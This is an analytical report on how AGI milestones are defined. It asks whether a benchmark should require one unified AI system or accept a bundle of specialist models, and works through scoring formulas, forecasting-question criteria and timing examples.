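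| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Both models are well behind the current frontier, so their totals mainly illustrate how the method works. The zero for storage means neither model could reliably retain what it learned from recent experience.

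Hendrycks and colleagues also use a single human as the point of comparison: a well-educated individual, not a "superhuman aggregate" of what all such individuals know. This standard is lower than the one in the harder Metaculus question, whose tasks might take several people.

Each of the ten abilities contributes at most 10 points, so a system can reach 100% only by getting full marks in all of them. At 100%, the average therefore works like a list of criteria that a system must meet in full. Below that, a system can fail a criterion completely and still score well. It could score 90% with a zero for long-term memory storage.

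### From an average to a penalty for weakness

This is where Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects. An average lets great strength in one ability make up for the absence of another, while in people the abilities depend on each other: reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs somewhere to store what one has learned. Fourati replaces the average with a family of means. For n abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ,

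AGI_p = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1, the formula is the arithmetic mean. At p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which a low score pulls down sharply. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so Fourati uses its limit, the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

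Take a hypothetical system with four abilities and scores of 90, 90, 90 and 10.

Arithmetic mean: (90 + 90 + 90 + 10) / 4 = 70

Geometric mean: (90 × 90 × 90 × 10)^(1/4) ≈ 52

Harmonic mean: 4 / (1/90 + 1/90 + 1/90 + 1/10) = 30

A system that scored 70 on every ability would get 70 from all three means. The means also differ in how much they rise when one ability improves. Raising the weak ability from 10 to 20 adds 2.5 points to the arithmetic mean, and so does raising one of the strong ones from 90 to 100. Raising the weak ability increases the harmonic mean from 30 to 48, while raising the strong one barely changes it.

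Fourati averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. His arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is 58%, one percentage point higher than the total Hendrycks and colleagues report.

A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, whatever the other scores are, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive floor. This gives GPT-5, which has one zero among ten abilities, a geometric mean of 16%. A floor a million times smaller would give about 4%. The measure is meant to penalize a missing ability steeply, but the exact size of the penalty depends partly on an arbitrary choice of floor.

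In a more informative simulation, Fourati raises GPT-5's score for memory storage, its weakest ability, from 0 to 30 out of 100 and leaves everything else unchanged. On the scores in the table above, this would raise the average only from 57 to 60, but it would raise the geometric mean to about 54, almost closing the gap between the two measures.

Fourati notes as outside support that his 24% for GPT-5 is closer than the average is to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, where two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's 7% is also close to its score of roughly 6% on a hard collection of reasoning problems. These matches are weak evidence because the percentages measure different things, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have changed the puzzle scores without any change in how balanced the models were.

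### A balanced bundle

Fourati's coherence measure reflects how even a system's scores are, not whether its abilities work together. Suppose four specialists each score 90 in a different one of the four abilities and 0 in the other three. Each has an arithmetic mean of 22.5 and, without the floor, a geometric mean of 0. But if someone enters the best score for each ability in the formula, all four scores are 90, and the result is 90 for every value of p. The bundle scores higher than the single system with one weak ability on all of Fourati's means, and the margin is widest on the strictest one.

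A single system can also have a very unbalanced profile of abilities, as AlphaGo does. Balance across abilities and construction as one system are separate properties, so a definition meant to require both has to state both.

The words "an AI" exclude a bundle of specialists, but the score by itself does not, because testing the ten abilities wouldn't necessarily expose a bundle. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted human tests that were designed to isolate abilities from each other, so a different specialist could take each one. Some items do combine abilities, such as forming a link between a sight and a sound and recalling one from the other, but a specialist could be built for those too.

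Bundles also help less when their members have similar gaps. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in every row of the table, so taking the better score for each ability still gives 57%. To raise the total, a bundle would need a member that is good at something GPT-5 is bad at, most obviously retaining new information.

Even the paper's measurements don't make clear how strictly to read "an AI". Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, in which ChatGPT chooses between a quick model and a slower reasoning model, and recorded the result as one AI's score.

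In the table below, a bundle means separate systems with nothing that connects them or chooses between them.

| Definition | Unit named | Would a bundle qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | "an agent" | No, unless whoever chooses between the systems counts as part of the agent |
| Pennachin and Goertzel | "a software program" | No; it must use its capabilities "in a unified way" |
| Wang and Goertzel | A "general-purpose capability" | Not if its members can do only what their designers planned |
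| Aguirre | One AI with autonomy, generality and intelligence | No |
| Morris and colleagues | "an AI system" | No, though a router over the same models might |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | "an AI" | No by the wording, though it could score 100% |
| Fourati | The scores of one system | No by the wording, though the formula would give it a high score |
| OpenAI's Charter | "highly autonomous systems" | Yes, if the systems may divide the work between them |
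| AI Impacts survey | "unaided machines" | Yes |
| Karnofsky, transformative AI | None; an effect on the world | Yes |
| Cotra, transformative AI | A program or "collection of computer programs" | Yes |

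## Why insist on one system rather than a bundle?

Long before anyone used the term AGI, people worried about separate successes that don't add up to a whole. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, made this complaint about experimental psychology in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (1973). Commenting on a set of new experiments, he praised them all but admitted that he couldn't see how they fitted together. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had studied one by one, and 24 either-or questions, such as nature versus nurture, that they never seemed to settle. Hundreds of papers had dealt with a single puzzle about how people recall different sounds played to each ear, and a new paper had just offered yet another explanation.

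One of his remedies was to build one program that could take the instructions for all the small experimental tasks and carry them out. He wrote that it had to "truly be a single system", or it wouldn't provide the integration he wanted. For example, one theory might explain a memory experiment by assuming that people can hold four items in mind, while another explains a reading experiment by assuming nine. Each could fit its own data, but a single program has one short-term memory, so its builder would have to pick one number and change at least one of the theories.

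Newell was trying to improve theories of the human mind, not to define a milestone for machines, but a list of AI tests has the same weakness if a different program can pass each test.

### Enough specialists for any list

If engineers can build a specialist for any test they know about in advance, a bundle of specialists can pass any list of such tests without containing anything general. A longer list raises the cost of building the bundle but doesn't solve the problem, because 400 tests need at most 400 specialists.

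This is the basic argument for the single-system requirement. It shows that passing a list of tests can't establish generality without the requirement, but not that the requirement is enough. Engineers could meet it without building a general system by putting all the specialists behind a switch that recognises each test, which the Metaculus phrase "cobbled together" is meant to exclude, or by training one network only on the listed tests.

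The premise about specialists doesn't hold for every test either. In a long conversation where the judge may bring up any subject, a program built only to pass would still have to know about many subjects. The argument is stronger for lists of narrow tests, such as an exam and a video game, than for lists that include an open-ended test.

### Evidence about everything else

No list of tests covers everything people want from a general system, so observers have to infer how it would do on other tasks. They can infer more from one system that passes several different kinds of test than from several systems that pass one each.

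A calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. Before testing, an observer gives a new system a 10% chance of being general. A general system would pass each of four tests with 90% probability, and a narrow one with 20% probability. The system passes all four.

General, and passes all four: 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.0656

Narrow, and passes all four: 0.9 × 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.0014

Chance that it is general, given the passes: 0.0656 / (0.0656 + 0.0014) ≈ 98%

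This works only if the tests are unlike each other, because the calculation treats the results as independent. If any system that passed one test would pass them all, four passes would count as one, and the chance would rise only to 33%. For a bundle, the chance would stay at 10%, because someone chose each member for passing its test, so the bundle would succeed whether or not any member was general.

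But the 20% for a narrow system assumes that its developers didn't prepare it for these tests. If they trained it on all four, it might pass just as often as a general one, and the observer would again learn nothing. Newell told psychologists to "know the method your subject is using" because they couldn't predict behaviour without it. Likewise, a score supports predictions about other tasks only if people know roughly how the system got it.

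### The exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum

Two people argued over this point on the Effective Altruism Forum after one of them wrote a post using the Metaculus AGI forecasts to warn of a danger to humanity. The other objected that most of the forecasts' criteria are narrow tasks, and that a system could meet them without being good at anything else.

The post's author replied that the point of having four such different criteria is that one unified system has to meet them all. Such a system, "not specifically trained for only those tasks", would be general enough to do many others. The critic answered that the question doesn't prohibit training a system for only those tasks. A lab could take an existing language model such as GPT-5 and fine-tune it (train it further) on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge. The same weights would handle all three, so there would be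 no separate sub-system for Montezuma's Revenge. The model could also explain its exam answers and report on its game, as the clause requires. Yet the extra training wouldn't make it good at unrelated tasks, and might make it worse at them.

The author accepted the point but added that nobody seemed to be doing this, although it already looked possible.

The critic is right that the clause doesn't restrict training. But the clause's last words, "a single system applicable to many problems", give the author some support, since a network that can do only four things hardly fits that description. The GPT-5 example is also weaker than it looks, because GPT-5 was already a broad model before any fine-tuning and can explain an exam answer because of that earlier training. A network trained from scratch on just the four criteria would be a cleaner example, but its training would have to prepare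 it for whatever a judge might ask in the Turing test, which the critic agreed is not a narrow task. So if meeting the Metaculus criteria does imply wide generality, the main reason is probably the Turing test, not the word "unified".

Whoever is right, the critic added, forecasters who read the clause differently are not forecasting the same event.

### Tasks that need several abilities at once

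*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should build societies of specialised models instead of ever-larger general ones, but it also contains some of the best material against a plain bundle. In one of its examples, a question about diabetic kidney disease may need specialist models for diabetes, kidneys, the heart, drugs and clinical guidelines. The drug model can't check whether a treatment is safe until the others supply the diagnosis and the state of the kidneys.

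In a simplified example, a bundle's diabetes model recommends a drug at the usual dose, which is right for most patients. Its kidney model correctly reports that this patient's kidneys work at a third of normal capacity, so the usual dose is too high if the body removes the drug through the kidneys. Each model would pass a test in its own subject, but the patient would still get the wrong dose because the diabetes model never received the kidney result. Many real tasks also require combining results from different subjects, so a bundle can pass every separate test and still fail at them.

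The obvious reply is to connect the specialists. Belova and colleagues propose a small general model, the orchestrator, that interprets the request and asks the user about anything unclear. It divides the problem into parts and decides which specialist handles each and in what order. The specialists can question each other. A final stage checks that their findings agree, compares the answer with outside standards such as clinical guidelines, and refers the case to a human expert if too much remains uncertain.

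They also warn that a "loose ensemble of domain models" isn't enough, and want specialist models to share structured knowledge, such as a graph that links diseases to symptoms and treatments. Specialists that exchange only free text may misinterpret each other's output, start from different assumptions or repeat each other's work. The Go experiments showed that the quality of the connection matters even between two parts.

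This argument is about communication, and it suggests another way to write a milestone. The list could include tasks that need several abilities at once, and developers could connect the parts however they liked. Newell similarly proposed that psychologists choose one complex task and explain all of it. He suggested chess, because players have to perceive, remember, search, plan and learn. He conceded that "no task is universal", so a few mixed tasks would still leave much untested.

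### Skill that developers can buy

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence. Skill depends on the knowledge and practice that developers supply as well as on the system's general ability. With enough data or built-in knowledge, developers can get a system to almost any score. ARC Prize describes this as a way to "buy" skill, which hides how well the system can generalise on its own.

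Chollet instead defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two programs reach the same score in an unfamiliar game, one after 10 hours of play and the other after 10,000, they have equal skill, but the first is much better at acquiring it. (A fair comparison would also take into account what each program knew at the start.)

A bundle is the easiest way to achieve skill at several tasks, because its developers can train each member separately. In a single network, training for the game may damage performance on the exam. The single-system requirement therefore makes the work harder, but developers can still meet it, as Reed and colleagues did with Gato.

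Chollet's argument supports unfamiliar tests more directly than it supports a single system, because tests that developers couldn't prepare for would reveal the limits of a bundle of fixed specialists, whether or not the rules allowed bundles.

Unfamiliar tests can also be too narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, accepts that more training data won't easily satisfy Chollet's standard, which compares a machine with an ordinary person facing a new puzzle. But it warns that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzles may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence. The single-system requirement becomes useful again here, because a talent for one kind of puzzle won't be enough if the same system has to cope with several unfamiliar tests of very different kinds.

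### What the collection can do

The main argument against the requirement is that people care about AGI because they want to know what will happen to jobs, or whether AI will become dangerous. Both depend on what AI systems can do together. If a company replaces its accountants with one program and its lawyers with another, both groups lose their jobs even though no single program does both kinds of work. Most of the consequences could therefore arrive before a milestone that requires one system is reached.

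In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) develops this view under the name "comprehensive AI services". He looks at how people produce AI systems, what services the systems perform, and what those services make possible, including a gradual "yet potentially thorough automation of human tasks". Researchers had usually pictured very advanced AI as a mind that rationally pursues goals. The services in Drexler's model include developing new services, so the collection, unlike a fixed set of specialists, can extend itself to tasks that nobody had planned for.

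The argument is more convincing about work than about risk. With a bundle, someone has to decide which services to use and for what. An owner who wants to make money without supervising anything might prefer a single agent that can follow the instruction "earn as much as you can" and work out the rest. Such an agent could pose dangers that separate services with the same abilities wouldn't pose under human direction, so people who worry about that kind of agent have a reason to track it separately.

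Danger could also come from a group of agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., 2025) argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, each below the level of AGI, with complementary skills and access to different tools. It compares such groups to corporations. A car company designs engines, negotiates with suppliers and runs a paint shop, though no employee can do all three. General intelligence would belong mainly to the group, so someone waiting for one general agent could miss it.

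*Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) offers a possible mechanism, using a mathematical model of agents that share resources such as a task list or codebase. Better routing, clearer protocols or less noise in their communication can tip the group into coordinated action without any agent becoming more capable, so testing the agents one at a time wouldn't detect the change. The agents' own ability still matters, since crude agents can sustain the roles of coder and reviewer but not a whole organisation. The result is theoretical and doesn't establish how often real groups of agents would behave this way.

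The members of such a patchwork divide up the work and exchange results, so it is no longer a bundle. *Distributional AGI Safety* therefore gives a good reason to evaluate the whole group as one system, but not to add up the scores of programs that have never interacted.

### Minds made of parts

Humans are the standard example of general intelligence, and human minds may themselves consist of specialised parts. If so, a machine can have specialised parts and still be generally intelligent, so how it is built is a poor test.

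Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, described the mind in *The Society of Mind* (1986) as a large number of simple agents, none of them intelligent alone. When a child builds a tower of blocks, one agent finds a block, another picks it up and another puts it in place. The philosopher Jerry Fodor divided the mind differently in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), arguing that perception and language rely on modules that work quickly and have little access to the rest of what a person knows. In a well-known illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after you have measured them. On Fodor's account, the illusion persists because the visual module has no access to what you learned by measuring.

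Fodor supports only half of the argument, though. He thought people form beliefs through processes that are not modular and can draw on anything a person knows. Someone who has measured the lines believes they are equal, whatever they look like. On his account, a human mind has specialised parts and something that can combine their results, which a bundle lacks.

The parts of a human mind also have general jobs. Vision, for example, helps with exams, games and model cars, and no part is innately dedicated to a test like the SAT. A machine built on Minsky's or Fodor's plan could therefore still satisfy the Metaculus clause. The structure of human minds is a good argument against requiring one undivided network, but a weak one against requiring integration.

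### Specialists as the easier route

Belova and colleagues make a more practical argument. They claim that large general models need ever more energy and money, and reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and coding, which already have rigorous abstractions. Small models trained on structured knowledge can do better in a particular field, and an orchestrator can combine them. If the combined models outperformed human experts in every field, they argue, the practical need for one unified general intelligence would become "less clear".

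Belova and colleagues' evidence for the individual specialists comes mostly from medicine. One model with 32 billion weights, trained on more than 24,000 reasoning tasks from a medical knowledge graph, beat larger general models on a test of 3,675 questions. Another, with 14 billion weights, learned from chains of one to three medical facts and could then handle questions that needed four or five. It beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded, on the hardest questions. These are good results for specialists, but they don't show that a society of specialists can cover every field. As evidence for routing, they cite a system that improved performance by 1.8 to 8.2%. They list integration complexity and coordination overhead as the key risks of their approach.

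They also propose choosing whichever model M has the highest value of

P(M) / (E(M) + λC(M))

where P is performance within a defined set of tasks, E is the energy the model uses over its lifetime, C is its economic cost, and λ sets how much that cost counts. Take a generalist that scores 95 with a combined energy and cost of 10, and a specialist that scores 90 with a combined figure of 1. The generalist gets 9.5 and the specialist gets 90. The formula gives no credit for anything the generalist can do outside the chosen tasks, so the preference for specialists is partly built into the measure.

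That may be a sensible way to choose a product for a clinic, but it doesn't settle what should count as AGI. If a bundle is an easier route to useful AI, that is a reason to build one, and perhaps to give bundles their own milestone. Belova and colleagues say that a society of specialists would approach general breadth as people add more of them. It would still have difficulty with a problem from a field that had no specialist. The orchestrator would at least have to recognise what kind of expertise was missing, and the more it could do to fill the gap by itself, the more general it would have to be.

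### When the parts communicate

The arguments for requiring a single system all hold against a bundle whose members never communicate, but they are weaker against one with a good orchestrator, shared information and a way to settle disagreements.

| Argument for one system | Against a bundle without communication | Against a well-integrated collection |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists can cover any finite list | Holds | Fails if the collection can also handle unlisted tasks; holds if it is only a switch between specialists built for the tests |
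| Passing unlike tests is evidence about other tasks | Holds | Fails if nobody chose or trained the parts for these tests |
| Many tasks need several abilities at once | Holds | Fails, provided the connections carry the information each part needs |
| Developers can buy skill | Holds | Still holds, as it does against a single network |

The argument from mixed tasks depends most directly on whether the models can communicate. If the kidney result reaches the drug model in time, it doesn't matter to the patient whether the two models share weights. Training for a known list of tests is a separate problem, because a lab can do that with an integrated collection of models just as it can with one network. A question writer worried about this would do better to keep some of the tests secret than to tighten the definition of "unified".

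## How much later does one system arrive than a bundle?

A single system can't reach a milestone before a bundle does. How much later it arrives depends on which kind of system first meets the hardest criterion, and sometimes there is no delay. The derivation below is original to this report.

### Two dates

Let a(s, c) be the date when someone first shows that system s meets criterion c. If that never happens, the date is infinitely late. A bundle meets each criterion as soon as any system does, so it reaches the milestone on the date of the last criterion to fall:

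B = max over c of [ min over s of a(s, c) ]

A single system reaches the milestone when it meets its own last criterion, and the first system to get there sets the date:

U = min over s of [ max over c of a(s, c) ]

U is never earlier than B. For any system s and any criterion c,

min over s′ of a(s′, c) ≤ a(s, c) ≤ max over c′ of a(s, c′)

The left side doesn't depend on s, and the right side doesn't depend on c, so the inequality holds for the criterion c that makes the left side latest and the system s that makes the right side earliest. This gives B ≤ U.

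Suppose a milestone has three criteria. P, Q and S are specialists, and R is a general system that develops later.

| System | First criterion | Second criterion | Third criterion | Whole list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2021 | Never | Never | Never |
| Q | Never | 2023 | Never | Never |
| S | Never | Never | 2022 | Never |
| R | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 |
| First of any kind | 2021 | 2023 | 2022 | |

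The bundle date B is 2023, the latest entry in the bottom row. The one-system date U is 2028, the earliest entry in the last column. The single-system requirement delays this milestone by five years.

Now suppose a router over P, Q and S counts as a system. It gets its own row in the table, and U falls to 2023 plus the time it takes to build the router. If building it takes six months, the delay shrinks from five years to six months, even though none of the specialists has improved.

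The building time includes making the router accurate enough, which is a much smaller problem than building R. For example, if the second criterion is a score of 90% on a test and Q scores 92%, a router that sends 3% of the questions to a specialist that can't answer them lowers the score to about 89% (0.97 × 92).

### When the delay disappears

The delay is zero if some system has met the whole list by the date when the last criterion is first met. In the example, R could have been the first to meet the second criterion, in 2023, having already met the other two. B and U would then both be 2023.

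A harder list can also remove the delay. If the list gains a fourth criterion that no system meets until R does in 2030, the bundle can't meet the full list before then either. B and U are both 2030, and the single-system requirement adds no delay. If a new specialist meets the fourth criterion in 2026 instead, B is 2026, U is still 2030, and the requirement adds four years.

These are dates of demonstration, and developers may have been able to meet the criteria earlier. R might have been able to do every task on the list in 2026 if someone had tried. Part of the delay may therefore come from a lack of interest in that particular combination of tasks.

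### Four criteria and three models

In March 2026, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick credited three different OpenAI models with meeting one each of the four criteria for weakly general AI. According to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only a 1984 Atari game. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported that he had posted the same tally in February. In the March post he joked that "the labs could do the funniest thing right now", which gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI* interprets as meaning that a lab could choose to meet the last criterion.

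| Criterion in question 3479 | Model in Mollick's tally | Year | Difference from the written criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | GPT-4.5 | 2025 | The conversations were short |
| Winograd schemas | GPT-3 | 2020 | Probably too early for the harder versions of the test |
| SAT mathematics | GPT-4 | 2023 | The system must read the questions from images |
| Montezuma's Revenge | None | | |

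The Turing test result comes from a study reported in 2025. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes how people conversed with another person and GPT-4.5 for five minutes, then guessed which was human. Five minutes gives a judge little time, but question 3479 doesn't set a minimum length.

The date for the Winograd schemas is the least reliable. Metaculus gives Winogrande as an example of a robust version of the challenge. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper reported a best score of about 78% on it, so a later model must have been the first to reach the required 90%. The uncertainty doesn't affect the bundle date as long as some model reached 90% before 2025, because the bundle date depends only on the latest of the dates.

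The three models that each met one criterion are successive versions from one developer, so GPT-4.5 could presumably solve the Winograd schemas and SAT problems that its predecessors solved. If so, B and U for these three criteria are both 2025, and the single-system requirement has caused no delay.

*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, a 2026 report by the AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, relies on a similar inference. Its table of results for GPT-6 Astra fills the row for Turing's test with "Prior GPT evidence". But the report doesn't credit Astra with OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced that proof, and Astra only formalised and verified it. It's reasonable to assume that a new model can do what its weaker predecessor did, but not that it can do what a stronger model did.

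Mollick also pointed out that forecasters expected weakly general AI later than they had before ChatGPT, but the recorded medians differ little. The median was 2028 a month before ChatGPT came out and May 2028 in June 2026. Between those dates, models met the SAT and Turing test criteria, by Mollick's count. Forecasters may have expected this progress all along, or they may have been waiting for a model to meet the game criterion.

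### All 24 rooms in 100 hours

The first level of Montezuma's Revenge is a pyramid of 24 rooms. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) shows that a player can finish the level with three of its four keys after visiting only 15 rooms. An agent can therefore complete the level without meeting the Metaculus criterion, which requires visiting all 24.

A score above the human level doesn't settle the matter either. AI Impacts' *Atari early* examines what "human" meant in such comparisons. The people were apparently professional game testers who had practised each game for about two hours, and their games lasted at most five minutes, which left them little time to explore.

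The time limit is also strict by the standards of the field. At 60 frames per second, 100 hours of play is 21.6 million frames:

100 × 60 × 60 × 60 = 21,600,000

The closest results come from Go-Explore, a search method that keeps an archive of the places it has reached. It returns to one of them, makes random moves from there and adds any new places to the archive. *TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) compared Go-Explore with a version that gives extra weight to places around an unvisited room. Each run had 60 million frames, or about 278 hours. Go-Explore found all 24 rooms in 62% of 50 runs, and the median successful run needed 42 million frames, or about 194 hours. The weighted version did no better, finding all 24 rooms in 60% of runs, with a median of 43 million frames for successful runs.

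Half of the successful runs were faster than the median, so some may have taken less than 100 hours. But in this phase Go-Explore returns to earlier places by loading a saved copy of the game. A player with only the standard controls would have to walk back each time, which would use up more of the 100 hours. Go-Explore also divides the game into places using knowledge its developers supplied, such as the importance of keys. This phase produces a set of recorded routes, and Go-Explore needs a second phase of training to turn them into an agent that can play reliably.

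Methods without saved games usually need far more play. According to Carlson, one family, which includes DeepMind's Agent57, uses tens of billions of frames. Ten billion frames is over five years of continuous play. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) tested a method that rewards an agent for improving its own predictions, and reports "non-trivial performance" within 20 million steps. That is about 93 hours if each step is one frame, or 370 hours if each step covers four, as in Carlson's runs. A non-trivial score doesn't mean that the agent saw every room. Most methods that reward exploration, as this one does, fail to score at all.

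Researchers have also combined language models with game-playing agents, though on a much smaller part of the game. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses only the first room, where the agent earns 100 points for taking the key and 300 for opening a door.

No published run by a specialist or a general system clearly meets the criterion. The game therefore plays the same role as the fourth criterion in the earlier example, because neither the bundle nor the single system has arrived until someone meets it. If Metaculus deleted the word "unified" from question 3479, the question would probably stay open. The trader who bet on NO in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* also named the "unified system" requirement, but so far the game alone has been enough to prevent a YES.

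This would change if someone found a Go-Explore run under 100 hours and the judges accepted saved games. A bundle would then already cover the list, and only the single-system requirement would keep the question open.

Much of the difficulty depends on the details of the criterion. In Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (2017), which closed to forecasts in August 2018, 90 forecasters estimated June 2019. Go-Explore surpassed human performance on the game in 2019, so the estimate looks good if competency means a high score from a specialist with unlimited practice. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) sets a limit of 30 minutes, 1/200 of the time in question 3479. One saved copy of the page shows a median of 29 January 2026.

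### General systems that play games

B and U could fall on the same day if a general system is the first to meet the Atari criterion. If a specialist meets it first, a delay begins, so it matters how close the general systems are to meeting it too.

*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes a test of OpenAI's Operator, an early agent that used a computer by looking at the screen. The tester thought the other three criteria had been met long before and wanted to test the game criterion. Because Operator saw poorly, the tester built a simpler platform game for it. Operator worked out how to use a poorly explained grappling tool, but it got stuck on a ladder because it couldn't see that it was climbing. It reached the goal only after the tester told it to keep pressing "up".

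The tester concluded that Operator satisfied the Atari criterion as its author originally intended it. That conclusion is generous, because the tester had designed the game around Operator's weaknesses, supplied the decisive hint, and thought the real game's visual and motor demands were far beyond Operator.

A newer system has done much better on a different game. In September 2026, an AI enthusiast called CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra play through Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* explains that the game stayed paused while the model thought, then ran the moves it had chosen. The attempt took about 24 hours and 3,336 tool calls, but a video without the pauses lasts about two hours.

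If only the time the game is running counts, Astra used a small fraction of the 100 hours that Metaculus allows. But it also received its character's position as data, whereas the Atari criterion permits only the picture on the screen. CozyBlaze warns against treating the run as a benchmark. Montezuma's Revenge also requires well-timed jumps, and it is unclear whether "real-time play" allows a system to pause the game to think.

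The Portal run makes Mollick's joke more plausible because it suggests that a determined lab could complete the list with one general system. But one participant in an online discussion of the question saw the game as more than a leftover. They called the Atari criterion "quite important" and thought that without it the question would be far from AGI.

### One algorithm or one set of weights

Whether one system already plays many Atari games depends on whether each row in the table of dates stands for an algorithm or a set of weights. In 2015, DeepMind's DQN learned many of the games with the same algorithm, although it scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge. In 2020, Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set. Researchers trained a new network for each game in both cases, so Agent57 is one system if a row stands for an algorithm but 57 systems if it stands for a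 set of weights.

Gato, in 2022, was one system in either sense, since the same weights handled both conversation and Atari games. This removed a doubt that had led one Metaculus forecaster to give a later date. The forecaster explained in an online comment that researchers might never get excited about combining language and game playing, in which case labs could have had the ability for years before anyone built a system that did both. The forecaster's date had been 2034, when the community's was 2042. After Gato, the forecaster moved to 2026, and also mentioned deferring somewhat to the community.

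The forecaster worried about the gap between what labs could do and what anyone would demonstrate, which delayed R until 2028 in the earlier example. Gato was good evidence that someone would combine the two abilities. But in October 2026 the question was still open and nobody had publicly given a leading language model the Atari test under the Metaculus conditions, so the forecaster's original doubt now looks better founded than the update.

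Other people thought Gato showed very little. In a discussion soon after its release, one machine-learning researcher compared it to a cloud drive full of specialist models, where prompting Gato was like choosing a file. DeepMind had needed the specialists first, to record their play as training data. According to this critic, the experiments also showed little or no benefit from learning unrelated tasks together. Others replied that some of the training data came from people, and that a single network would outperform a collection of specialists once its experience of old tasks helped it with new ones.

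The critic's description of Gato matters more for the timing of a milestone than the verdict does. If developers can copy specialists into a single network, U can't be much later than B. The delay is the time the copying takes, just as it was the time needed to build the router. But this holds only if the copies are good enough, and many of Gato's were much weaker than the originals.

Copying may also fail to meet the Atari criterion. If the hours the recorded specialists spent training count towards the 100-hour limit, a network like Gato would probably be far over it.

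### The mathematics olympiad

The delay can be measured on the International Mathematical Olympiad, which has six problems worth seven points each. In July 2024, Google DeepMind tried two specialized systems on that year's problems. AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, solved three, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither solved the remaining two, both in combinatorics.

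Together, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. AlphaProof's 21 points alone would have been one short of silver, and AlphaGeometry 2's 7 wouldn't have earned any medal.

A year later, a general model did better than both specialists together. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 olympiad, which met the gold-medal standard, according to *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) by AI Forecast Ledger, a site that checks public predictions about AI.

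| Standard | First bundle | First single system | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver or better | July 2024, AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 | July 2025, Gemini Deep Think | At most one year |
| Gold | July 2025, Gemini Deep Think | July 2025, Gemini Deep Think | None |

The delay for silver is an upper limit because the olympiad takes place only once a year. A general model might have reached that standard in the autumn of 2024, when there was no contest to show it. There was no delay for gold, because the first system to reach it was a general one. If the pair had scored one more point in 2024, the single-system requirement would have delayed gold by up to a year.

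With that point, people would also have had to decide whether two programs could win one medal. Nobody had to decide this to resolve forecasting questions about olympiad gold, because 28 points wasn't gold whether or not the two programs counted as one system. AI Forecast Ledger counts the prediction of a gold medal as correct because of Gemini Deep Think's score, so that result doesn't depend on whether the pair would have counted as one system.

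General models have continued to improve. *hurtling through 2026*, a forum post that checks a list of AI milestones, notes that the models that won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad all failed to solve problem 6, usually the hardest. In July 2026, several AI systems got a perfect score of 42.

The olympiad is a favourable case for the single system. Its problems are all mathematical, so a general model that improves at reasoning improves at most of them together, and leading labs had a public contest to aim for. A list that combines an admissions exam with a 1984 video game has much less overlap in skills and is much less of a public target, so the delay could be longer there even if each ability is achievable.

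## Is a product that routes between several models one system?

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it called the product "unified", the same adjective the Metaculus questions use. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) lists three parts under the heading "One unified system": a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. OpenAI was mainly describing what users would see. According to Fortune (2025), chief executive Sam Altman presented the router as a fix for a confusing list of models.

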